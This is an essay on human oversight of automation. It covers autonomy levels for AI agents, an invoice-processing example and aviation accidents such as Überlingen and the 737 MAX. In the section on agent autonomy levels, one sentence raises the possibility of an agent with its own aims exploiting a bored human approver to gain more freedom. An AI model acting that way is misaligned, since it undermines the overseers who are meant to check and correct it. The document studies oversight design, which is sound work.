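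For the invoice agent, the trigger could be the number of exceptions waiting for Ines. When more than 100 are waiting, the agent might raise the limit for routine payments from €1,000 to €3,000, so that some of them no longer need her attention. This would help at the end of the month, when she is busiest.

Changing the limit with the length of the queue would also cause new problems. Hancock calls repeated switching between manual and automatic control problematic in the long run because people perform worse when they take over, give up or resume a task. Ines would have to remember which limit applied on which day to know whether a €2,500 payment was normal. The agent would get more freedom just when she had the least time to look at its list. The limit could also keep going up and down, since raising it shortens the queue, and a shorter queue lowers it again. A designer can prevent this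 by setting two thresholds, so that the limit goes up at 100 waiting invoices and comes down only at 40, but Ines then has one more rule to remember.

Designers must also decide whether the software or Ines makes the switch. The software may misjudge when she needs help, but leaving it to her gives her another task when she can least handle one.

Dividing a task by its parts avoids the repeated handovers. Hancock's example is a low-flying aircraft in which the automation holds the height while the pilot steers. Each party keeps the same job throughout, although the pilot still has to watch the height, because an error in it would be fatal. This only works if the task divides naturally into parts, and many tasks don't. Invoice processing turned out to have a separable part, the bank details, which Ines always handles, however long the queue is.

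### Levels for AI agents

The older scales were made for machines with a fixed set of functions that the designer knew in advance. An AI agent with a web browser and a company login can do thousands of things that nobody listed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines levels by the user's role. It treats autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and separates this from what the agent can do. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. The paper also separates autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all night unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

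| Level | User's role | Control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, can edit what the agent produces and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over or edit directly |
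| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who asks an agent to help her understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The request and the agent's model and tools are the same at each level. At level 2, the user might let the agent summarise reports while she analyses the data herself. At level 4, the agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and contacts her mainly when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format.

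This partly answers the complaint that levels ignore the person's job, because each level specifies what the user does and how. However, the numbers don't correspond to the older ones. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer needs approval for the action it has selected. Feng's approver sees only actions someone has marked as consequential, plus whatever the agent can't resolve, so "the user approves" can describe much looser control than it did in 1978. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and whether an agent with its own aims could exploit a bored approver to gain more freedom.

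A user can also have several roles with the same agent. Ines is an operator for bank details and close to an observer for routine invoices, although she can still remove a payment from the list. A single label for the whole agent would hide this difference, as would a single number on the 1978 scale.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would run it on a set of tasks without a user's help, then gradually add user involvement until the agent reached a required success rate. The amount of involvement it needed would determine its level.

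This test seems to confuse an agent's ability with its developers' design choices, which the rest of the scheme keeps apart. An agent may fail without a user because it can't do the task, or because its developers built it to stop and ask. Both kinds of agent would get the same low level, but only the second would become more autonomous if its developers removed an instruction.

### Capability and permission

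Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can technically do separately from what the company lets it do. They grade capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. At C3 a system can complete a task that someone has defined, and at C4 it can work out the tasks from a goal. At A2 it may only advise. At A3 it may act under supervision if a person approves the action, or if someone can reverse it or limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

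Reviewers begin with the system's capability level, which limits how much autonomy is allowed. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, consider less autonomy. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system has to be redesigned. Much depends on whether someone can undo an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

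ExxonMobil reportedly permits two of its systems to do less than they are capable of. One finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job. Its capability is rated C4, but the company limits its permission to A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 written field reports a year from oil and gas wells. Its capability is rated C3, but it may only advise (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

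Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng's scheme for offering no procedure for assessing capability or the consequences of a mistake, and their own framework supplies one. The hardest step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, still comes from a questionnaire the company already had. They say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they give no error rates and don't compare the deployments with the same systems at a higher level. The cases do show that a company can use the framework to reach a decision and explain it, which the older scales did not help the drilling engineers do.

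The ceiling is also questionable. A standing order at a bank pays the rent every month without reasoning or approval, and it is safe because it can do only one thing. As a C1 system, it would be limited to A1, where a system acts only when a person asks. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table.

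Keeping the two ratings apart lets a company change its mind without testing the software again. It could start the invoice agent at A2, move it to A3 once Ines was satisfied with its advice, and move it back if something went wrong. This is a form of adaptive allocation with months between changes, so Ines would have time to get used to each one. Knowing when to move the agent would be difficult. If it made one mistake in 200 routine invoices, her weekly sample of 20 would include a mistake only about once every ten weeks.

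## What does human-centred automation require?

Designers who practise human-centred automation start with the person who is accountable for the result, and work out what the machine must be like for that person to stay in command. Levels and permissions instead describe what a machine may do, and the person's job follows from that.

The approach came from airline cockpits. By the 1980s flight computers could navigate, adjust the engines and follow a planned route for most of a flight, and two pilots did work that had once needed three. Accident rates stayed level or fell. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Billings (1991) gives automatic devices some of the credit. For example, American airliners flew into the ground much less often after airlines began fitting ground-proximity warnings in 1975. But Billings also saw a new kind of accident, in which the automation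 failed without the crew knowing, or worked as designed but the crew misunderstood it. In 1989 the US airlines' trade association complained that the industry lacked a "scientifically based philosophy of automation", and Billings tried to supply one in his report.

### Billings's principles

Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command bears final responsibility for the safety of a flight. Billings concludes from this that the pilot must be in command. His other six principles set out what command requires. Accidents and devices from his report, and two crashes soon after it, show what each principle rules out.

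A pilot is not in command if automation can take a vital decision away from them. Some engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle whenever it turned too fast, even if the other engines had stopped, and the crew could not disable this feature. Protecting an engine is usually sensible, but a pilot with only one engine left may prefer to risk damaging it.

To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, which means taking a real part in flying the aircraft or managing its systems. In 1985 one of the four engines on a China Airlines 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the left wing down to compensate. Meanwhile the aircraft slowed as the crew tried to restart the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived to 9,500 feet before the crew regained control. Billings thinks the crew had become too remote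 from what the machine was doing. He would give pilots meaningful tasks throughout a flight, such as confirming the landing speeds that the computer has looked up. He admits that nobody knew how to stop such confirmations from becoming perfunctory, the same problem Ines had when she approved every invoice.

An involved pilot also has to be informed. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), they selected the wrong mode (a setting that determines what the autopilot tries to do), and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, three to four times as fast as they intended. The displays for the two modes looked very similar, and the crew did not notice the mistake in time. Keeping pilots informed therefore requires displays that a tired pilot could not easily confuse.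 Adding more displays doesn't always help, and Billings warns that too much information can be as dangerous as too little.

Pilots must be able to monitor the automation, since any machine can fail. This principle rules out safety devices that can fail without alerting the crew. In 1987 a Northwest airliner took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. It crashed, and only one person on board survived. The crew had not used the checklist that should have revealed the mistake, and the system that should have warned them was not working.

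Monitoring is only useful if pilots know what the machine should be doing, so the automation must be predictable. It should not change mode unless the crew asked for the change or could have foreseen it. Modern autopilots can change mode without a direct command, depending on their internal logic and sensor readings. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally missed the signs of a misunderstanding on their displays and noticed only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

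People fail too, so the automation must monitor the pilots. Crews of twin-engine airliners have at least twice closed the fuel valves to both engines. Doing so in the air is almost certainly a mistake, so the system must ask for confirmation before carrying out such a command. Other errors are harder to catch, because a computer can't distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has stopped paying attention. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that takes the idea further by having the pilot fly while the automation monitors and steps in when needed.

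The last principle is that each party must know the other's intent. For a machine, this means having data about the plan, such as the route the pilots have entered. Pilots landing at Nagoya in 1994 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. As Gawron describes it, the autopilot adjusted the aircraft to climb while the pilots, who believed they had cancelled the mode, pushed the nose down towards the runway. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed. The principle rules out designs that let a pilot and an autopilot pursue opposite aims through the same controls without the pilot realising it.

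Pilots can be in command in this sense without being able to do everything by hand. Billings accepts automatic landings in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye. For other manoeuvres too precise for a pilot, he wants the crew to be able to follow what is happening and have a safe way out.

### Automating whatever can be automated

The trade association recalled that in the 1970s and early 1980s, the industry thought it should automate as much as possible. Wiener and Curry had already questioned this in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). Billings quotes their point that any task can be automated and the question is whether it should be. Billings wants designers to consider whether automating a function would improve the pilot's abilities or awareness, and whether leaving it manual would keep the pilot more involved.

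The two approaches lead to different cockpits. Flight computers reduced pilots' work during the quiet cruise but added programming during the busy descent. A designer who automates whatever the technology allows might consider the automation successful in both phases, because the computer can handle them. Billings would give pilots more help during the descent and possibly more to do on a long cruise.

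Human-centred automation need not mean less automation. In an Australian survey that Gawron describes, pilots did not consider their aircraft too automated, but they reported trouble selecting modes, knowing what the autopilot was doing and getting adequate feedback from it. In the later book *Aviation Automation*, Billings attributes the main problems to automation's complexity, autonomy, opacity and coupling (parts that affect one another). Designers could reduce at least the opacity without removing any of the machine's functions.

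Woods and Sarter add that almost every designer claims to be human-centred already. In their account, well-intentioned developers build the technology first, predict that it will help people, and test near the end whether anyone can use it. By then they can change the screens, but the machine's basic behaviour is difficult to alter.

### Starting with the pilot's role

Billings assumed that a pilot would be in command and worked out what that pilot needed. In 2015 the NASA researcher Paul Schutte asked why an aircraft needs a pilot at all. An autopilot flies more precisely than a person and never gets bored, so a designer who gives each task to whichever does it better will assign nearly all the flying to the autopilot. In Schutte's view, the pilot is there to deal with situations that nobody foresaw.

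The designer then lists what the pilot needs to know and control to do this, and provisionally gives the pilot every task that helps. Flying by hand helps a lot, because someone who is steering knows where the aircraft is and how it is behaving. But it is tiring, and people forget things such as levelling off at the right altitude. The designer therefore has the pilot make the major changes of course and altitude, the autopilot hold the course between them, and the software remind the pilot when the next change is due.

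Schutte also wants an autopilot in difficulty to warn the pilot and keep flying until the pilot has taken over. An early warning might have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747. This kind of handover can't work in every case, since an autopilot that has lost its speed readings may be unable to fly safely even for a few seconds.

The same method would change the invoice agent. If Dana's company needs Ines mainly to spot trouble that no rule covers, she has to know what ordinary invoices look like. The designer might give her all 200 invoices that a few regular suppliers send each month, even though the agent could process them faster. At two minutes each, they would take her just under seven hours a month.

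Schutte based his proposal on research into boredom, stress and human error, and did not report a trial of the cockpit he had in mind. The first step of his method may also become outdated quickly, because he regarded creativity and adaptability as uniquely human and AI agents can now improvise too. As they improve, a designer following his method would have to give people a smaller role or justify their current one by something other than ability, such as their accountability for the outcome, which was Billings's starting point.

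### Who is in command of a network?

Billings and Schutte both had in mind a crew and its aircraft, but many systems are not controlled from one place. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that the standard models of how people work with automation assume one person and one machine, although researchers widely regard them as human-centred. Several teams fighting a wildfire, by contrast, may share maps, radios and forecasting software, and take over one another's jobs as the fire moves.

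Grote, Weyer and Stanton's (2014) journal editorial, *Beyond human-centred automation*, discusses people and machines that work together in "multi-layered networks". The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in which a controller and an on-board warning system gave one crew opposite instructions, shows how divided control can be. A related argument is that some technology has become too complex for anyone to control fully. On this view, designers should accept that limit, tell operators where their control ends and relieve them of some of their responsibility, while designers, regulators and the organisations that run the system would have to take on more.

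Billings would agree that responsibility and control belong together. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls him objecting to plans under which air traffic controllers would have relied on software to detect conflicts between aircraft but remained responsible for preventing collisions. Billings wanted operators to have enough authority to match their responsibility. The argument from limited control instead supports reducing operators' responsibility to match what they can do.

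Suppose the invoice agent pays a €900 bill twice. Ines had a day to remove the second payment from a list of about 80. The supplier's software had sent the bill again under a new number, the agent's vendor had recently changed the language model, and Dana's company had decided that bills under €1,000 needed no approval. Billings would want the company to give Ines a realistic way to catch the duplicate, perhaps by highlighting identical amounts from the same supplier. Under the argument from limited control, the vendor and the company would bear most of the responsibility. Ines would still answer for changes to bank details, because she alone makes them.

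Billings's principle can still apply in a network where no operator has full control. His pilots didn't have full control either, since they never controlled the weather, other aircraft or the maintenance of their own planes. Command meant that someone on the spot could act on what they knew, and an operator in a network can have that power too.

The conclusion about responsibility is more convincing. *Liability and automation* (2011), a paper on air traffic management, reports that liability still fell almost exclusively on pilots and controllers, although automation had turned some of their tasks into supervision. The title of TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* compares operators, who may be blamed for a system they could barely influence, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The researcher interviewed there says that responsibility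 must always lie with people, never with an "autonomous system", and that users need a realistic chance to intervene.

However, dividing responsibility according to control is also difficult, because somebody has to work out how much control each party had, and after an accident every party has a reason to claim that it had very little. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) goes further and describes responsible action in therapy as something people and machines produce jointly. That may describe the work well, but a therapist still has to know when it is their job to stop the machine.

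Billings's principle is most useful while a failure is still happening. He argued that digital systems fail in unpredictable ways, so someone must be able to detect a failure and carry on without the system. A court can later divide responsibility among five companies, but that won't help an aircraft while it is losing height. According to Dekker, Billings also had an ethical objection to software that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious to them, which he took as a sign that the system's developers and managers did not trust the controllers.

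A company could keep the principle of command for deciding who can intervene, but assign responsibility for the result according to how much control each party actually had. It would also have to tell operators where their control ends. For instance, Ines's screen could show the time after which she can no longer stop a payment.

### Can high automation and high control coexist?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the assumption, built into the ten-step scale of automation, that a person loses some control as the machine gains it. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can be high or low on each. A piano has little automation and leaves almost everything to the player. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control at the moment it inflates. A digital camera can be high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure but lets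 the photographer choose the picture, preview it and override the settings.

The camera is a favourable case because photographers can see most mistakes immediately, and a bad picture usually means only that they have to try again. The crew of the China Airlines 747 also had plenty of automation and a full set of controls, but the autopilot's corrections hid how close they were to losing the aircraft, so they did not know when to use those controls.

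A single example, such as a camera, is enough to prove that high automation and high control can coexist. Shneiderman's claim that designers can usually achieve both matters more to them, and an experiment could test it. Researchers could give two groups the same highly automated system but provide only one with previews, overrides and an undo button, then plant errors and record how many each group caught and reversed in time. It would be evidence against the claim if the extra controls made no difference, or helped only because people stopped using the automation. It would also be evidence against the claim if, in many kinds of work, more automation always made people worse at recovering from failures, whatever controls they had. Shneiderman already accepts exceptions such as airbags, which have to act faster than a person can.

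The evidence so far supports his view for some kinds of automation. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* cites an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which suggests that automating only the collection and analysis of information usually improves routine performance without making people worse at handling failures. Most of the experiments in that analysis used students, and the finding does not extend to machines that also choose what to do.

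### Does the approach work?

Følstad and colleagues looked for ways automation could strengthen people's agency, meaning what they are able to do and achieve. In the first of their three case studies, a project was developing software to help air traffic controllers schedule arrivals and departures. Its researchers said that controllers working in sequence sometimes made choices that looked good locally but caused problems for colleagues further along. If the software handled the smaller decisions and negotiated the details between locations, controllers could work on longer-term plans across several of them.

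The second case concerned software for managing public emergencies. Too little automation seemed to limit crisis managers, because they had to configure the system themselves and many lacked the technical knowledge. They wanted it to find the right action plans and checklists automatically, but they also wanted to be able to stop it and improvise. In the third case, sensors would help staff evacuate airports and stadiums by detecting how crowds were moving and suggesting new routes.

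These studies make it plausible that people can gain agency from automation, but they don't measure any gain. They report what 24 people said in interviews, workshops and focus groups, 18 of whom represented the projects developing the systems. One participant in the evacuation study pointed out that an owner who wanted to cut costs could have each employee monitor five times as many cameras. The same software could therefore give staff better information for their decisions or less time to make each one.

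The later history of cockpits is discouraging, but it doesn't clearly test Billings's principles. *The FAA Human Factors Team Report* recounts how the crash at Nagoya, another at Cali and an incident in Connecticut led the US regulator to investigate how crews and cockpit systems worked together. The investigators reported in 1996, five years after Billings. Gawron writes that in 2013 a working group still found that pilots confused autopilot modes, made errors programming flight computers and sometimes relied too much on automation.

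From Woods and Sarter's account, it seems more likely that designers did not follow the principles than that the principles failed. Cockpits had accumulated modes to suit different airlines, and different aircraft used different names for modes that did the same thing. Simplifying the modes would have required competing companies in several countries to cooperate.

The evidence for individual principles is better. In research that Gawron describes, Vakil and Hansman counted the possible paths through the automated systems of four Boeing models and found that changes between modes were extremely complex. The 93 pilots they surveyed identified the same mode changes as problematic. These findings support Billings's demand for predictable automation, but they don't show how many accidents a simpler design would prevent.

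Woods and Sarter also consider the moving map, which shows pilots where the aircraft is and where it is going, a clear success. Pilots had no equally good display for following the aircraft's planned climbs and descents. Such a display is harder to build because it has to show how height, position and time change together.

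## Who has the last word when a person and a machine disagree?

Billings wanted the pilot to be in command. But airline pilots must immediately obey a collision-avoidance system's order to climb or descend, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. Aviation authorities made this rule explicit after two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

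### How TCAS keeps two aircraft apart

The order comes from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), an onboard computer. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the account of the accident by the US regulator, the FAA, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. From the replies it calculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest to each other. Above 20,000 feet, a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic" when that moment is 48 seconds away. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not change course. At 35 seconds the voice gives an order, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".

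If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, the gap between the aircraft grows by 1,000 feet every 20 seconds if they move in opposite directions, but doesn't grow at all if they move in the same direction. TCAS cannot carry out the manoeuvre itself, so a crew that follows its instruction to descend is relying on the other crew to climb.

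### A controller alone at night

One of the two aircraft was a DHL Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels, with only its two pilots on board. The other was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on routes that crossed at right angles, in German airspace controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened to the Tupolev.

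Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens with different scales and talking on two radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Technicians working on the system that night had put the radar into a reduced mode that did not show conflict warnings on the screen, and the controller did not know this. A warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

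The technicians had switched off the main telephone lines too, and the backup was faulty, so the Zurich controller lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen. Meanwhile, a controller in Karlsruhe had received a warning about the two aircraft on his screen and couldn't get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller needed to act at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but he noticed the conflict a minute too late.

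### The last 50 seconds

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute when both crews heard "traffic, traffic", 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet, and to hurry because of crossing traffic. The pilot pushed the nose down as the controller finished speaking. In the same second, the Tupolev's TCAS called "climb, climb" and the Boeing's called "descend, descend".

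The Boeing's captain was flying alone because his copilot was in the toilet. He switched off the autopilot within two seconds and followed the TCAS instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying pulled back briefly, then pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated his order to descend. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, when it was ahead on their left.

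He then saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned to the Airbus, whose crew had called him twice. TCAS did not send its orders to the ground, so he didn't know that the Boeing's crew had received one. His radar could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported the descent seven seconds later, as soon as the frequency was free, but the Airbus was transmitting at the same time and he didn't hear them. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

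TCAS could already reverse an order if a crew went the wrong way. But its designers had set strict conditions for reversals, including a minimum height difference between the aircraft, because frequent reversals would have made pilots distrust the system. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same height, so they did not meet those conditions.

### Two sensible orders and one collision

The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also given one. According to the FAA, the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The collision resulted from the combination of the two crews' choices.

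| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Both descend and collide | Tupolev passes below |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes above |

Only one of the four combinations is fatal, and neither crew could tell they were in it. A second source of orders usually makes a system safer because it can catch the first one's mistakes. But it can make the system more dangerous if people don't know which source takes priority, or have learned different rules about it. A crew that consistently follows the "wrong" source may be safer than one that chooses sensibly each time, because others can predict what it will do.

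The documents available in 2002 gave different answers. The international procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS orders. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, yet elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. The Boeing crew had clearer instructions, based on an American circular, and had practised in a simulator. The Tupolev pilots had no such practice because their airline had no simulator with TCAS.

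ICAO (2022), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency, reproduces clear training guidance from 1997 that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. But the agency had not put this into the main rules, and the BFU found that the guidance partly contradicted them.

The FAA concludes that each crew followed the procedures it had learned. That is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition in their manual. But they had only seconds to compare one passage with another, and the BFU believes they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

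A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS ordered a climb, but its crew kept descending. A DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board. Japanese investigators did not recommend that ICAO stress the need to obey TCAS until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

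### The rule after Überlingen

ICAO's council adopted changes on 13 March 2003 that applied from 27 November 2003. ICAO (2003) records a new requirement for airlines' manuals to cover collision avoidance and the use of TCAS. Under ICAO's revised procedures, pilots must follow the TCAS advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

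TCAS takes priority over the controller partly because it has better information. FlightGlobal, reporting on a later safety bulletin, explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS also intervenes only after the controller's efforts to keep aircraft apart have failed, so giving the controller priority would disable it in the situation it was built for. Neither the pilot nor the controller can tell the other aircraft's computer that they have changed the plan.

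Pilots can't reliably judge by sight when to overrule TCAS, the cockpit system that tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. German guidance in 2002 let them disregard a resolution advisory (RA) if they could see the other aircraft and decided that no change of course was necessary. But at night they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says pilots should be trained to obey the advisory even when they believe they have identified the other aircraft.

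Warnings of a stall, a sudden change in the wind or the ground ahead take precedence over TCAS advisories, and pilots may disobey an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Aviation therefore ranks TCAS above the controller but below the systems that give those warnings. A pilot with 35 seconds left needs only this ranking, though Weyer and Reineke saw a deeper conflict between central control and self-organisation.

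Engineers supplemented the ranking in 2008 with a version of TCAS that can reverse its orders in more situations, including some in which one crew disobeys. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to controllers' screens, which would have shown the Zurich controller what the Boeing was about to do.

### When the machine limits the person

Airbus uses a different rule for flying by hand. On its A320, the pilot moves a stick and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or slowing into a stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. This system, called flight-envelope protection, lets the pilot choose where to go and blocks only what the computers calculate to be dangerous.

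The protection helped in January 2009, when a US Airways A320 lost both engines after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River in New York. All 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. With no engines and very little time, he didn't also have to track the exact angle at which the wings would stop producing enough lift.

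But the computers need correct data. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 reported that the aircraft's nose was dangerously high while it was cruising normally. The protection pushed the nose down twice, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring at least 119. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

Boeing's large fly-by-wire aircraft have softer limits. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. The crew of a China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 pulled about five times the force of gravity while recovering, and a hard limit of 2.5 times might have left them too little height. But an aircraft with Airbus's limit on banking might not have rolled over in the first place, so one rescue isn't enough to show which design is safer. A fair comparison would also have to count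 the accidents that each kind of limit prevents, and there is little record of those.

### When the person can override

Under the third rule, the machine can act but the person can switch it off. This worked on the evening of 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Bali to Jakarta. Soon after take-off, the aircraft began pushing its own nose down. The crew turned off the electric motor responsible, adjusted the tail by hand with a wheel and landed safely. They did not know why it had happened, and the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out how they had stopped it.

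The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, with the same fault. They fought the nose-down movements more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

The cause in both cases was software called MCAS. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push it down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and when that sensor failed, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. If the pilot pressed the trim switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS paused, then started again a few seconds later.

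Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, so a pilot who relied on experience would have pulled back on the column without stopping the trim.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing checklist. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real aircraft, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew's instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent faults was pushing the nose down.

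The Ethiopian crew did find the right switches, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. But the engines were still at take-off power, and by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Both crews had the authority to override the machine, but lacked the control to do so in time. An override is useful only if the person can notice that the machine is acting, knows how to stop it, and is strong and quick enough to do so. Boeing addressed some of these problems by redesigning MCAS, which now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push harder than a pilot can correct by pulling on the column.

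The three rules suit different situations. Obeying the machine makes sense when it has better information, time is short and other people's safety depends on a predictable response, as with TCAS. Hard limits suit dangers that a computer can measure reliably and that people almost never have a reason to risk. An override is better when the machine's data may be wrong and the person has another way to check. MCAS served its pilots badly because it acted on one unreliable measurement and left them to guess what it was doing, though they could have corrected it.

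### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators to a car's crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the nearest human tends to absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, however little control that person had, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light only showed that the valve had received the signal to close.

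The Überlingen collision partly supports her argument. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. The investigators and the courts looked beyond the controller's actions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, received the most criticism in the final report and accepted that its training and safety management had been deficient. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its staff, including three managers, of negligent homicide.

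So blame does not always stay with the nearest person. Elish chose a few cases to illustrate a pattern, and those cases can't show how common it is. The nearest person may also have had real control. Nothing in the aircraft would have stopped the Tupolev's pilots from climbing, but they lacked a clear rule and didn't know that the Boeing was descending too. Judging them fairly means considering what they could have known as well as what they could have done.

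### Feeling less in control

People who work with automation may also feel less control over the outcome. Bruno Berberian and colleagues tested this in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic, while the computer handled varying amounts of the decision and its execution. As automation increased, participants rated their feeling of control lower.

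The experimenters also used an indirect measure. When people deliberately cause something, such as a tone by pressing a key, they tend to perceive the delay between the action and its result as shorter than it is. In this experiment, the delay seemed longer at higher levels of automation, which suggests a weaker sense of having caused the result. The meaning of this measure is disputed, because Marc Buehner (2012) found that delays also seem shorter when a machine is the cause. However, the participants' own ratings also suggested a weaker sense of having caused the result, so the finding doesn't depend on this measure alone.

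Participants at the higher levels did control less, so their weaker feeling of control was partly accurate. That feeling becomes a problem if the person still has to step in. Someone who feels that the computer is avoiding the traffic may be slower to ask whether it has missed an aircraft, though the experiment did not measure that. Feeling less control also does not necessarily mean accepting less blame. In the study of discrimination in bank loans, people with an AI teammate took slightly more responsibility than those with a human one.

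### Can responsibility be shared?

Kropp and Renner reject the search for a single responsible party. Their example is Noah, a boy whose careful handwashing during the pandemic turned into a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and the electrical conductance of his skin, and alerts him when his stress is rising so that he can resist the urge to wash. If it misreads his stress, the cause could lie in the sensor, the software, the therapists' interpretation or his family's reaction. Noah's behaviour is also partly automatic, and the wristband may adjust its thresholds as it learns. Kropp and Renner therefore see agency as emerging from the whole network.

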